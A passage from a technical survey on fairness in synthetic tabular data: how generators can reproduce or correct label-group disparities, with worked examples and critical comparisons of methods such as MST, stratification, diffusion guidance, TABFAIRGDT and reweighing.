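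Correction also has a cost in accuracy, which Kamiran and Calders calculate for a perfect predictor of the recorded labels. To remove the gap while keeping the overall rate of positive predictions, it has to get at least this share of people wrong:

2q(1 − q) × gap = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.214 = 0.09

If the overall rate of high-income predictions must stay the same, the predictions change for 90 of the 1,000 people. If the overall rate may change, the minimum is 64, reached by predicting high incomes for 64 more women. The changes are errors if the labels are right. If the labels come from biased decisions, some of the 90 changes may be improvements, and Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is then debatable.

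### Different uses need different tables

Researchers and auditors generally need the real disparity. An economist who used the independence table to estimate the income gap between women and men would find none. Andrey and colleagues also mention showing synthetic records to people, for example in medical training. Records that misrepresent a group may affect how practitioners treat its members.

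Correction is easiest to defend for training data whose labels record earlier decisions. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that matches candidates with jobs and counts a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. If companies have systematically favoured white men for senior positions, a model trained on a faithful copy of the records will learn to favour them too.

When the pandemic stopped exams in England in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades that matched each school's earlier results. According to Wachter and colleagues, this capped the grades of strong students at schools that had done badly before, and disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the grades were raised in line with teachers' predictions. Although the algorithm did not generate synthetic data, it also aimed to match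 a historical distribution and largely succeeded.

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor of the recorded labels always satisfies it. Thirteen of the 20 measures in a 2018 review are bias preserving, including equal opportunity and equalised odds. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect predictor can fail it. For decisions about people, they recommend bias transforming measures, arguing that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. They add that the choice matters less for diagnosis and investigation.

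A defender of reproduction can reply that a faithful copy does not force anyone to train an uncorrected model, since anyone who has the real table can calculate the reweighing weights from it. If a publisher releases only corrected data, users cannot recover the real table, because the independence table keeps only the column totals.

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, give the main argument for correcting the data before release anyway. Users may not know that the data is biased, or may not know how to remove the bias from their models, so they would make the publisher responsible for it. Abroshan and colleagues point out that no dataset can prevent a user from building an unfair model, for example one that accepts only men. They aim instead for data on which the most accurate model is also a fair one, so that users who care only about accuracy still end up with a fair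 model.

Which argument is stronger depends on who will use the data. A statistics office that serves researchers has good reason to publish a faithful copy, while a company that supplies training data to many developers has more reason to publish a corrected one. A publisher can also release both versions with clear labels. If the faithful version is differentially private, deriving the corrected one from it uses no additional privacy budget. DECAF can produce versions for several definitions of fairness after a single training run.

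People who train on corrected data still need some faithful data for testing. Van Breugel and colleagues define a synthetic dataset as fair if the best predictor trained on it is fair when used on a specified population, normally the real one. Testing on more of the corrected data could make a model look fair when it would still treat real people unequally.

### When equal rates are the wrong criterion

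Abroshan and colleagues and van Breugel and colleagues both discuss college admissions in which women were rejected more often than men. At Berkeley, this happened because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Abroshan and colleagues conclude that requiring equal overall admission rates would not be ideal. If the departments treated men and women alike, equalising the overall rates would mean favouring women in at least some of them.

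The alternative is to require equal rates only among people who are alike in some respect R that counts as a legitimate reason for a difference, such as the choice of department:

P(Y=1 | A=0, R=r) = P(Y=1 | A=1, R=r), for every r

van Breugel and colleagues call this conditional fairness when it applies to a model's predictions. Abroshan and colleagues impose it on the labels of the synthetic data.

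Suppose occupation counts as a legitimate reason for differences in income in the 1,000-person example. Women and men should then have the same rate of high income within each occupation. That requirement gives the same table as the generator that left out the link between sex and income, with about 51 high-earning women and a gap of 11.2 points.

That table was an error when the aim was to copy the real data, but here it is the intended result. A recipient cannot judge whether the generator worked without knowing whether its maker meant to reproduce the real joint distribution or replace it.

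Deciding which factors count as legitimate is difficult. In the example, 50% of the men are managers but only 20% of the women. If employers were less willing to promote women, accepting occupation as legitimate would build that discrimination into the target. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be highly political and that developers may pick the factors that suit them. They want developers to publish the factors along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge the choice.

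The target varies widely with R, the set of factors accepted as legitimate. If R is empty, the label must be independent of group, while if R includes every feature, the condition removes only the label differences between women and men who are identical in all the other columns.

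## Methods for making a generator meet the target

Once someone has chosen a target table of label and group proportions, a generator has to produce records that match it. Some methods fix P(Y, A) directly, so the output matches the table even if the generator is poor. Others only push the generator towards the table, so the user has to check how closely the output matches.

### Measuring label and group together

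The simplest way to reproduce the real joint distribution is to have a marginals-based synthesizer count the label and the protected attribute together. In *Winning the NIST Contest*, McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) call the three steps of such a synthesizer *select* (choosing sets of columns), *measure* (taking counts with Gaussian noise) and *generate* (fitting a distribution and drawing records from it). Fitting is needed because the noise makes the tables contradict one another. For instance, the table of sex and income might imply 304 women, while the table of sex and occupation implies 297.

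The paper's sample program specifies the selected sets in one line of code, so it is easy to add the pair of label and protected attribute. The generator will then reproduce their joint distribution about as accurately as the noise allows.

MST may leave the pair out unless someone adds it. MST keeps the tree of pairs with the highest total mutual information, which excludes any two columns already connected by a chain of more strongly related pairs. In the 1,000-person example, the mutual information is 0.091 for occupation and income, 0.042 for sex and occupation, and 0.029 for sex and income. A tree on three columns has only two links, so MST omits the link between sex and income. It then produces the same output as the earlier generator without that link, which shrank the gap from 21.4 points to 11.2. Proxies make this omission likely, because a column closely related to both sex and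 income provides the chain.

Forcing the pair of sex and income into the tree restores the income gap but removes another link. If the tree links income to both sex and occupation, it loses the link between sex and occupation, and 34% of the synthetic women are managers instead of 20%. A user can measure all three pairs, but *Quantitative Auditing* warns that fitting becomes intractable as more pairs are added and that the algorithms work best on trees.

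With a fixed privacy budget, adding a table increases the noise only slightly. Every table needs the same amount of noise, whatever its columns, and if the budget is split equally, the standard deviation of that noise grows with the square root of the number of tables. A tree on twelve columns needs 23 tables (12 single columns and 11 pairs), and adding a 24th increases the noise in all of them by about 2%.

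The noise still limits the match. The sample program uses noise with a standard deviation of 50, which would be larger than the count of 30 high-earning women in a dataset of 1,000 people. That much noise matters far less in the contest's practice data, which has about 661,000 records from the 1940 US census. One of the contest's three scoring criteria covered income inequality and the gender wage gap in each city. McKenna and colleagues say it was relatively easy to score well on this criterion because a single accurate table of sex, city and wages was enough. According to *Quantitative Auditing*, the winners added that table by hand. The paper leaves such additions out of its own audits to keep the method general.

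Some synthesizers adjust their selection of attribute pairs as they run. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables, describes MWEM-PGM, which adds one pair per round by privately choosing the pair on which the current model has the largest error. It will include the pair of label and protected attribute only if the error on that pair is among the largest in the dataset.

### Requesting each cell from a conditional generator

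Another approach is to choose the label and group first and generate the features afterwards. The user draws a cell (y, a) from the target table T, then asks a generator G for features x that suit that cell:

Q(x, y, a) = T(y, a) · G(x | y, a)

Within each cell, G's probabilities sum to 1 over all possible features, so summing both sides over x gives Q(y, a) = T(y, a). The joint distribution of y and a therefore matches the target exactly, even if G is poor. Random draws still vary, so 1,000 draws from a table with 7.5% high-earning women will typically give 75 of them, plus or minus 8. Requesting exactly 75 removes this variation.

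All the remaining error is in the features. If P(x | y, a) is the real distribution of features within a cell, the total variation distance between the output and a perfect version of it is

Σ T(y, a) · TV(G(· | y, a), P(· | y, a))

Each cell's error adds to the distance in proportion to the cell's share of the target. Suppose the generator gets the features of high-earning women completely wrong. This adds 0.03 to the distance if the target is the real table, but 0.25 if the target is four equal cells. Enlarging a small cell also enlarges the effect of its errors, and small cells usually have the least training data.

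The match is exact only if each generated record belongs to the cell that the user requested. Some generators produce the label and protected attribute themselves, and these may differ from the request. Suppose the target has 75 high-earning and 225 low-earning women, and one in five requests for a high-earning woman yields a low-earning one. The output then has 60 high-earning women, so 20% of the women are high earners instead of 25%. Discarding the wrong records and generating replacements corrects this. Overwriting the labels would also correct the counts, but the relabeled women would have the features of low earners.

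Many existing generators can take requests of this kind. Yang and colleagues explain that GReaT, for example, can start with any combination of column names and values and fill in the rest of the record.

Fitting a separate generator to each cell is a more reliable way to produce records from the requested cell. In *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) fit a private synthesizer to each group, which they call stratification. Andrey and colleagues later did the same, but they used some of the privacy budget to count each group's members, whereas Rosenblatt and colleagues assume the group sizes are public, for example from a census. Rosenblatt and colleagues' groups can be combinations of attributes, such as race, gender identity and income. If income is the label, those groups are the cells of the joint distribution, and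 the published sizes determine P(Y, A) exactly.

The experiments defined groups by characteristics such as sex and race, but not by the label. They compared stratified and ordinary versions of MST, AIM and a third synthesizer, GEM, at six privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to 5, using American Community Survey records to predict employment. At ε = 1 and above, stratifying lowered classifier accuracy by at most about two points, and it clearly reduced overall usefulness only below ε = 0.1. It also reduced "parity error" for all three synthesizers. Parity error adds up the relative errors in a statistic, such as a mean, for each group and for the whole population, so it does not measure the gap between groups. However, AIM did well on three-way marginals without stratification at large budgets, and stratifying may have increased its error.

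The method depends on published sizes that describe the right population, and a particular hospital's patients may differ from the census. Wrong sizes distort only the number of records in each group when the strata are groups, but they directly distort the label rates within groups when each stratum combines a label and a group.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Yang and colleagues apply the idea of requesting a cell to a diffusion model. At each step of generation, a network estimates the noise ε in the current noisy record z. The researchers train the network to do this with or without being told the record's label c or sensitive attribute s. During generation, they combine the estimates. Leaving out a smoothing term, the formula is

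ε̄ = ε(z) + w[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] + wμ[ε(z, s) − ε(z)]

The first bracket moves the record towards the requested label, and the second moves it towards the requested group. The weight w sets the strength of both. The gating factor μ switches off the second correction wherever the label-based and attribute-based estimates differ by more than a threshold, so that requests for a group do not distort the label too much. For several attributes, such as sex and race, the formula has one gated correction for each.

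The match is approximate. Adding the two corrections gives the right estimate for a combination of label and group if label and group are independent given the noisy record, but they may not be. The gate can weaken the request further. Yang and colleagues show the resulting joint distributions as bar charts, which look balanced on Adult, but do not report how far they are from the target.

The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing records, with half of each dataset for training. The researchers trained CatBoost classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real people, with sex as the protected attribute for Adult and COMPAS and age for the bank. They measured fairness with ratios, where 100% means equality. The demographic parity ratio is another name for disparate impact, and the equalised odds ratio is the smaller of the corresponding ratios for true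 and false positive rates. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Training data | Demographic parity ratio | Equalised odds ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.2% | 40.2% | 89.1% |
| TabSyn (no fairness method) | 43.8% | 38.6% | 86.0% |
| Fair Class Balancing (oversampling) | 56.0% | 54.4% | 86.4% |
| TabFairGAN | 44.7% | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 68.4% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

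In 2024 this was a large improvement in fairness for a small loss of accuracy. However, the demographic parity ratio on Adult was 54.3%, slightly below TabFairGAN's 55.4% and far below the usual threshold of 80%. Generation was also slow, taking about 1,200 seconds for a dataset that TabSyn produced in under three seconds.

As a control, the researchers replaced the sensitive columns with uniformly distributed values and left the other columns unchanged. On the real Adult records, this barely changed the demographic parity ratio, which went from 30.9% to 30.7%. They conclude that overwriting the sensitive columns without regenerating the features is not enough. But the same replacement raised TabFairGAN's average ratio from 44.7% to 66.2%, almost as high as their own method's.

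Users can choose a partial correction by setting a balancing level i from 0 to 10. For people with the same label, it moves each group's share y towards the average share ȳ:

y_balanced = y + (ȳ − y) · i/10

In the 1,000-person example, level 5 changes the high earners from 30 women and 220 men to 77.5 women and 172.5 men, and the low earners from 270 women and 480 men to 322.5 women and 427.5 men. The share of women who are high earners becomes 19.4%, and the share of men becomes 28.8%. The gap falls from 21.4 percentage points to 9.4, which is a drop of more than half because the group sizes also change. Yang and colleagues combined accuracy and fairness in one score, giving AUC a weight of one half and each of two fairness ratios a weight of one quarter. The score was highest at level 10 for Adult and the bank data and at level 9 for COMPAS, but a user who cared more about accuracy would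 give AUC more weight.

### Equal group sizes do not equalise group rates

A later diffusion method, from *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026), controls only the protected attribute. It first trains a network to compress records into codes and reconstruct them. A diffusion model then refines rough reconstructions into finished records, given the protected attribute. To generate a record, the method picks one of two groups with equal probability, which the paper claims "enforces demographic parity by construction".

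It does not. The method's output has the distribution

Q(x, y, a) = ½ · P(x, y | a)

if the diffusion model has learned its task perfectly. Summing over the features gives Q(Y=1 | a) = P(Y=1 | a), so each group keeps its real rate. For the 1,000 people, the result would be the earlier target with equal group sizes and real rates, which leaves the gap at 21.4 points.

The same problem appears in the paper's own formula for the parity gap of a classifier g:

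| E[g | a = 0] − E[g | a = 1] |

This formula does not include the group sizes, so equalising them cannot change its value. Nagesh and colleagues argue that the guidance brings the two groups' distributions closer together. But they also explain that guidance stronger than 1 pushes records further towards their own group's distribution, and that a strength of 1, which they used in the experiments, is ordinary conditional sampling. They concede in their limitations section that the method has no theoretical guarantee of fairness.

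The results were nevertheless fairly good, with an average demographic parity ratio of 70.2% and an equalised odds ratio of 68.6% on the three datasets that Yang and colleagues used. The paper reports these as improvements of 47% and 100% over Yang and colleagues' method. However, five of the six fairness figures it lists for that method are those of TabDDPM, which has no fairness correction. The published averages for Yang and colleagues' method are 68.4% and 71.4%, so the new method is slightly better on demographic parity and slightly worse on equalised odds.

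It is also much less accurate, with an average AUC of 70.8% against 84.7% for Yang and colleagues, although the two studies used different classifiers and data splits. On COMPAS the AUC was 60.9%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. Poor training data can shrink a fairness gap by itself, so the fairness ratios are weak evidence that the method works as intended. The ratios also varied a lot between runs, and the demographic parity ratio on the bank data had a standard deviation of 23.6 points over three seeds. The paper does not report the group rates in the synthetic labels, which would have directly tested whether the method works as intended.

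In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Private, Fair, and Balanced Tabular Data Synthesis*, Fazeliasl, Kong and colleagues (2026) give their generator the protected attribute as an input, so users can set the group sizes exactly. For the COMPAS data, they requested equal numbers from eight ethnic groups and used the COMPAS tool's risk category, rather than rearrest, as the label. Without further correction, the generator labelled 14.6% of African-American defendants and 5.8% of Asian defendants high-risk. The researchers note that these rates follow the real data.

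### Penalising disparity during training

To change the group rates, Fazeliasl and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for mutual information between the label and the protected attribute. The percentages for four of the eight groups were as follows:

| | Low risk, no penalty | Low risk, penalty | High risk, no penalty | High risk, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 60.3 | 62.1 | 14.6 | 10.3 |
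| Asian | 82.6 | 63.5 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| Caucasian | 73.4 | 62.9 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
| Native American | 67.3 | 61.8 | 11.5 | 17.1 |

The penalty reduced the range of low-risk rates across all eight groups from 22.3 points to 6.5. The range of high-risk rates fell less, from 9.8 points to 7.0, and Native Americans ended up with the highest rate. The paper reports that mutual information fell from 0.0263 to 0.00001, but for groups of equal size, the published rates imply a value of about 0.004. A second network estimates the mutual information during training by maximising a lower bound on it, so the estimate may be too low. Users should therefore calculate the group rates instead of relying on the penalty's value.

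Tiwald and colleagues use a simpler penalty. Their generator minimises a weighted sum of an accuracy loss, which measures how well it fits the real data, and a fairness loss proportional to the violation of parity. The user sets the weights.

A penalty usually leaves some of the gap. Suppose the real gap is g₀ and the accuracy loss is the squared difference between g₀ and the synthetic gap g. With a penalty of λ times the squared gap, the generator minimises

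(g₀ − g)² + λg²

The minimum is at g = g₀/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, a gap of 21.4 points falls to 10.7, and reducing it to one point requires a λ of about 20. Real losses are more complicated, but Tiwald and colleagues also found that some disparity remained on Adult, with high-income rates of about 22% for women and 25% for men. They also applied the penalty to four groups defined by race and sex. The rates again became more equal but still differed, and Tiwald and colleagues suggest a larger fairness weight.

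They also tested whether a proxy could preserve the disparity. They added a column to Adult that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic data, this column was still related to sex, but both were much more weakly related to income. A logistic regression trained on the original version of the fair data gave women and men similar scores when tested on real people. Its AUC was 88.3%, compared with 91.2% for a model trained on real data, and its F1 score fell further, from 67.0% to 59.8%.

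TabFairGAN, a GAN for tables, first trains to imitate the real data, then continues with a loss that also penalizes the parity gap. The generator can reduce such a loss in unintended ways, including by changing features. Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) found in *TABFAIRGDT* that TabFairGAN and three other fair generators produced men recorded as wives and women recorded as husbands, combinations that do not occur in the real Adult data. Similar errors in medical data could produce male patients who are pregnant.

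### Generating the label last

Panagiotou and colleagues avoid these impossible combinations by correcting only the label, not the features. Their method, TABFAIRGDT, generates one column at a time, using a decision tree to predict each column from the earlier ones. The tree sorts records into final groups, called leaves, and the method draws each synthetic value from the real values in the record's leaf. It generates the features first, then the protected attribute, then the label.

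The tree for the label uses the features but not the protected attribute. The correction works as follows:

1. Give each leaf its more common label, and calculate the parity gap in these labels.
2. Find the leaves where switching the label would reduce the gap, and rank them by how much gap they remove for each unit of accuracy lost.
3. Select leaves in that order until the gap is gone.
4. In each selected leaf, replace the probability p of a positive label with p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ.

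The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. In a selected leaf with p = 0.8, λ = 0.3 lowers the probability to 0.62. At λ = 1, the formula swaps the two probabilities and gives 0.2, although the paper's example for this setting gives 0.

This does not guarantee equal rates in the synthetic data, because the method uses each leaf's more common label when it searches for leaves, but draws the final labels from the leaf's probabilities. Suppose the tree for the 1,000-person example has two leaves, managers and clerks. Low income is the more common label in both, since 47.1% of managers and 9.7% of clerks have high incomes. The calculated gap is therefore zero, and the method changes nothing. But the labels it draws have a gap of 11.2 points, because a larger share of men than women are managers. This is an extreme case, since a larger tree would usually have some leaves where high income is more common,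 but the two gaps can differ in any tree.

The researchers evaluated the method at λ = 1 on six datasets, training classifiers on synthetic records and testing them on real ones. The table shows the parity gap in the classifiers' predictions, measured in percentage points. TabularARGN is a commercial generator that aligns the groups' whole distributions of label probabilities, and FSMOTE adds records to small cells by interpolating between existing ones. The Utah and Alabama datasets are ACSIncome data from those states.

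| Training data | Adult | Dutch census | Bank | KDD census | Utah | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 17.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.6 | 11.1 |
| TABFAIRGDT | 7.8 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| TabularARGN | 7.1 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| FSMOTE | 22.5 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 7.6 |

On average, TABFAIRGDT reduced the gap by 48% and AUC by 1.9%. TABFAIRGDT and TabularARGN both reduced the gap on all six datasets, and TabularARGN reduced it more on three of them. TabFairGAN increased the gap on the bank and KDD data. PreFair, which combines marginals with a causal model and also provides differential privacy, achieved larger reductions where it worked, but its data was nearly useless for prediction on those two datasets.

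TABFAIRGDT took about one second on an ordinary processor to learn from and generate 10,000 records with ten columns, compared with eleven seconds for TabularARGN on a graphics card. But TABFAIRGDT handles only yes-or-no labels and two groups, and even at its strongest setting, about two thirds of the gap in Utah remained.

### Adjusting finished records

The last opportunity to match the target is after generation. Suppose the target is the real table, and a generator trained on the 1,000 people produces 40 high-earning women, 220 low-earning women, 240 high-earning men and 500 low-earning men. Both column totals are wrong, and the gap is 17.0 points instead of 21.4.

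Iterative proportional fitting, an old statistical technique, adjusts a table to given totals by scaling one set of totals at a time. To get 300 women and 700 men, multiply the women's cells by 300/260 and the men's by 700/740. Then multiply the high-income cells by 250/273.2 and the low-income cells by 750/726.8 to get the right number of high earners:

| | High-earning women | Low-earning women | High-earning men | Low-earning men | All women | All high earners |
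|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 40 | 220 | 240 | 500 | 260 | 280 |
| After scaling the groups | 46.2 | 253.8 | 227.0 | 473.0 | 300 | 273.2 |
| After scaling the labels | 42.2 | 261.9 | 207.8 | 488.1 | 304.2 | 250 |
| Target | 30 | 270 | 220 | 480 | 300 | 250 |

The second scaling slightly changes the number of women, so the procedure repeats until both totals are right. The gap is 16.0 points after the first pass and settles at 15.9, further from the real value than before. Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant never changes the odds ratio, which is the women's odds of a high income divided by the men's. The ratio therefore stays at 0.38, but it is 0.24 in the real data. Fitting the totals for sex and income cannot correct an error in the relation between them.

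If the full target table is available, weighting each record by its cell's target count divided by the cell's generated count matches the target exactly in one step. The weights are 0.75 for high-earning women, 1.23 for low-earning women, 0.92 for high-earning men and 0.96 for low-earning men. Reweighing is the special case in which the target makes label and group independent. Iterative fitting is still useful when there are several overlapping targets, such as one table for income and sex and another for income and race. Each pass scales the weights to match one table and then the other.

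Weights are awkward if the recipient's software ignores them. Resampling avoids this by drawing records with probabilities proportional to their weights, but it introduces some chance variation and many duplicates. With a generator, the user can instead produce more records than necessary and discard the surplus. If 3% of the generator's records are high-earning women and the target has 75 of them, about 2,500 records will usually contain nearly enough, and the user can keep generating until every cell is full. The result matches the target exactly without duplicates. But no weight can restore a cell for which the generator produces no records, and the quality of the features within each cell still depends on the generator.

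Another method is to edit the records. *SoK* describes a private synthesizer that draws initial records one column at a time, then repeatedly changes individual values until the table's marginals match noisy targets. If label and group are among the measured pairs, this brings P(Y, A) close to its target. However, the edits can distort relations that the synthesizer did not measure. For example, changing a woman's income to match a target can leave her with an occupation and education that rarely go with that income.

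## Why a fair joint distribution can still train an unfair model

A generator can match its target table of labels and groups exactly and still produce data that trains an unfair model. The reason is that the distribution of whole records has two factors:

P(X, A, Y) = P(A, Y) · P(X | A, Y)

The target fixes the joint distribution of label and group, but not the distribution of features within each combination of the two, such as the jobs and education of high-earning women. With two groups and two labels, the target fixes only three free numbers. Ten yes-or-no features add 1,023 free numbers for each of the four combinations, or 4,092 in total. These largely determine which features a model learns to associate with a high income.

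### A gap that appears only on real people

In the corrected version of the 1,000-person example, income is independent of sex, and 25% of women and 25% of men are high earners. Suppose that in each group, 80% of high earners and 20% of everyone else have a degree.

In the corrected data, 200 of the 350 people with a degree (57%) are high earners, compared with 50 of the 650 people without one. A model that predicts the more likely label therefore predicts a high income for everyone with a degree and for no one else. Here 35% of women and 35% of men have a degree, so the predictions have no parity gap.

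Among the real people, 10% of women and 31.4% of men are high earners, so the model predicts a high income for these shares:

Women: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

Men: 0.314 × 0.80 + 0.686 × 0.20 = 38.9%

The gap is 12.9 points, although the generator made no mistakes. More of the real men have high incomes, so more of them have degrees.

The correction does help a model that uses sex as an input. Trained on the real data, such a model would predict a low income for every woman, because only 24 of the 78 women with degrees are high earners, compared with 176 of the 272 men with degrees. Its gap would be 38.9 points. But a model without the sex column would learn the same rule from the real and corrected data, so the correction would not change its predictions.

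Whether the remaining 12.9 points are unfair depends on the criterion. The model identifies 80% of the high earners in each group and wrongly selects 20% of the low earners, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds. Whenever the error rates are equal across groups,

gap in predictions = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in real labels

which here is 0.6 × 21.4, or 12.9. If the real rates differ, a model with equal error rates can satisfy demographic parity only if it cannot tell high earners from low earners at all.

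### Proxies and unequal error rates

In that example, a degree was equally informative about women and men. Many features are not. Let f(x) be 1 if a model gives a positive prediction to someone with features x, and 0 otherwise. The true positive rate of group a, which equal opportunity compares, is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) = Σ f(x) · P(x | a, Y=1)

The joint distribution P(Y, A) does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the result only by changing the rule f that the model learns. Equalised odds also compares the same sum for Y = 0. A generator can therefore reproduce P(Y, A) exactly without ensuring that either criterion holds.

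Occupation shows what can go wrong. In the real data of the earlier example, 60 of the 300 women and 350 of the 700 men are managers, and everyone else is a clerk. Reweighing makes income independent of sex but leaves the occupations within each cell unchanged. In the reweighed data, 44.9% of managers and 11.2% of clerks have high incomes. Suppose a lender trains a model on this data without the sex column and approves anyone whose predicted probability of a high income is above 40%. It then approves all the managers and none of the clerks:

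| Share approved | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighed data | 26.7% | 47.2% |
| Real people | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Real high earners | 60.0% | 79.5% |
| Real low earners | 15.6% | 36.5% |

The labels in the reweighed data have no gap between the groups, but the model's predictions on that data have a gap of 20.6 points. On real people, the prediction gap is 30 points, and both error rates differ between the groups by about 20 points.

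The lender had already deleted the sex column. Deleting it can even undo part of the correction, as the gaps between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on real people show:

| Training data | With the sex column | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.4 points | 11.2 points |
| Reweighed | 3.7 points | 10.1 points |

Fewer women than men are managers, so the reweighed data can have equal overall rates of high income only if women have higher rates than men within each occupation. Among managers, 56% of women and 42% of men have high incomes. A model trained with the sex column can learn this difference and raise women's scores. Without that column, it learns only that managers are more likely to have high incomes, and reweighing has almost no effect.

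*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for this kind of correction to work. First, among people with the same label, the features that help predict it must have the same distribution in every group. Second, within each group, the remaining features must carry no information about the label or the useful features. The best model for the corrected data then performs equally well no matter how strongly label and group are related in the population where it is used. The degree meets these conditions, but occupation does not, because it is related to sex and also to income within each sex.

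One experiment tested the correction on images of handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise, whose colour represented the protected attribute. When the colour was related to the label only by coincidence, correcting the joint distribution reduced the violation of equalised odds from 0.54 to 0.02. In another version, where the colour depended on both the label and the protected attribute, the violation after correction was 0.55, and the model misclassified almost every image in the worst-off group.

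Balancing the training data only partly worked when the task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women and 7% of the men were blond. Balancing reduced the violation of equalised odds from 0.24 to 0.13 and raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 31% to 67%, still below the overall accuracy of 84%.

In an earlier study of photographs, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found less benefit. They selected images so that each activity, such as cooking, appeared equally often with men and women. They then trained a second model to guess the person's gender from the outputs of a model trained on these images. The second model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% before balancing. Guessing from the balanced labels alone was right only 54% of the time, close to chance. Part of the gap between 74.8% and 54% may arise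 because the outputs were detailed scores while the labels were yes or no.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women than with men, the model will predict cooking too often for women, even though the dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking.

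### Fair labels and unfair predictions in tabular data

The same problem occurs with tabular generators. Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, used a parity penalty to generate data with nearly equal label rates. They trained decision trees on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. These are the average parity gaps over five runs, in percentage points, with standard deviations:

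| | Real labels | Synthetic labels | Predictions on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 19.5 | 0.9 ± 2.7 | 8.2 ± 3.8 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 12.6 | 0.1 ± 1.1 | 6.0 ± 5.6 |
| COMPAS (race) | 25.8 | 0.9 ± 10.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 |
| Law school (race) | 30.2 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 15.3 ± 7.2 |

For COMPAS, the label was a high score from the risk tool, not rearrest. Rajabi and Garibay attribute the large remaining gap to a proxy, the defendant's recommended level of supervision, which had a 0.76 correlation with the risk score. This is plausible, but the COMPAS result is unclear because the gap in the synthetic tables averaged 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 10.2, so some tables had large gaps in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average. The bank data is a cleaner test because its synthetic labels were close to parity in every run. The results omit the gap for a tree trained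 on real records, so it is unclear how much the correction helped.

They also tested a method that adjusts the features to make the groups look alike. On the bank data, it left a gap of 12.2 points in the labels, almost as large as the original. But the trees trained on this data had a gap of only 5.0 points on real people, about the same as those trained on TabFairGAN's table, which had equal labels across the groups.

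Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, tested whether changing the penalty weight would solve the problem. They reproduced some of the TabFairGAN results, then trained classifiers on synthetic data generated with penalties ranging from weak to strong and tested them on real data. Over most of that range, the synthetic labels had a low parity gap, but the classifiers' predictions on real data had a high one.

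The two exceptions were at the extremes of the penalty. When it was very weak, the synthetic labels were unequal across groups. When it was very strong, the generator collapsed and gave nearly every record the most common label. A classifier trained on such data is useless because it predicts the same outcome for almost everyone, which is also why it treats the groups equally.

The size of the remaining gap also depends on the downstream model and the people it is used on. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, studied this using simulations and two samples of heart failure patients, for whom the models predicted death in hospital. How adding synthetic records affected fairness depended on the design of the prediction algorithm and on how closely the new patients resembled those in the training data. A generator that helps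 produce a fair model in one hospital might therefore fail to do so in another.

### Equalising the predicted probabilities

Krchova and colleagues call synthetic data "naively fair" if its labels satisfy demographic parity but the models trained on it do not make fair predictions. Duplicating records of high-earning women until both groups have the same rate of high income is one way to produce it. Their alternative aims for strong statistical parity. If Z is a model's score and t the threshold for a positive prediction, this requires

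P(Z ≥ t | A=0) = P(Z ≥ t | A=1), for every t

The method changes the labels of the disadvantaged group after the synthetic records have been generated:

1. Train a classifier on the synthetic data to estimate each record's probability of a positive label.
2. Compare the women's probabilities with the men's at 100 evenly spaced ranks, and fit a linear function that converts the women's values into the men's.
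3. Apply this function to each woman's probability and draw a new label for her from the result.

A woman who ranks above 90% of women then has about the same probability of a positive label as a man who ranks above 90% of men. In the group of 1,000 people, the method would raise the women's rate of high income to the men's 31.4%, giving about 94 high-earning women and 314 high earners in total. Unlike duplication, it aligns the whole range of probabilities as well as their average. Users can apply part of the correction by mixing the old and new probabilities.

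The experiments used Adult and a Dutch census dataset in which the label is having a prestigious occupation. For each dataset, Krchova and colleagues fitted the generator to 80% of the real records, produced ten synthetic tables, and tested four types of classifier on the other 20%. They averaged the absolute parity gap over 101 thresholds. These are the results for XGBoost, a widely used classifier:

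| Training data | Adult, gap (points) | Adult, AUC | Dutch census, gap (points) | Dutch census, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.8 | 92.9% | 28.9 | 91.3% |
| Synthetic, no correction | 19.8 | 92.0% | 29.1 | 91.1% |
| Synthetic, half correction | 9.4 | 91.1% | 14.2 | 90.1% |
| Synthetic, full correction | 1.3 | 88.9% | 1.8 | 86.2% |

The full correction almost eliminated the gap on real people. The paper reports a maximum AUC loss of 5 points, but its results include a random forest on the Dutch data that lost 6.1. The results do not include a classifier trained on naively fair data, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from equalising the whole distribution.

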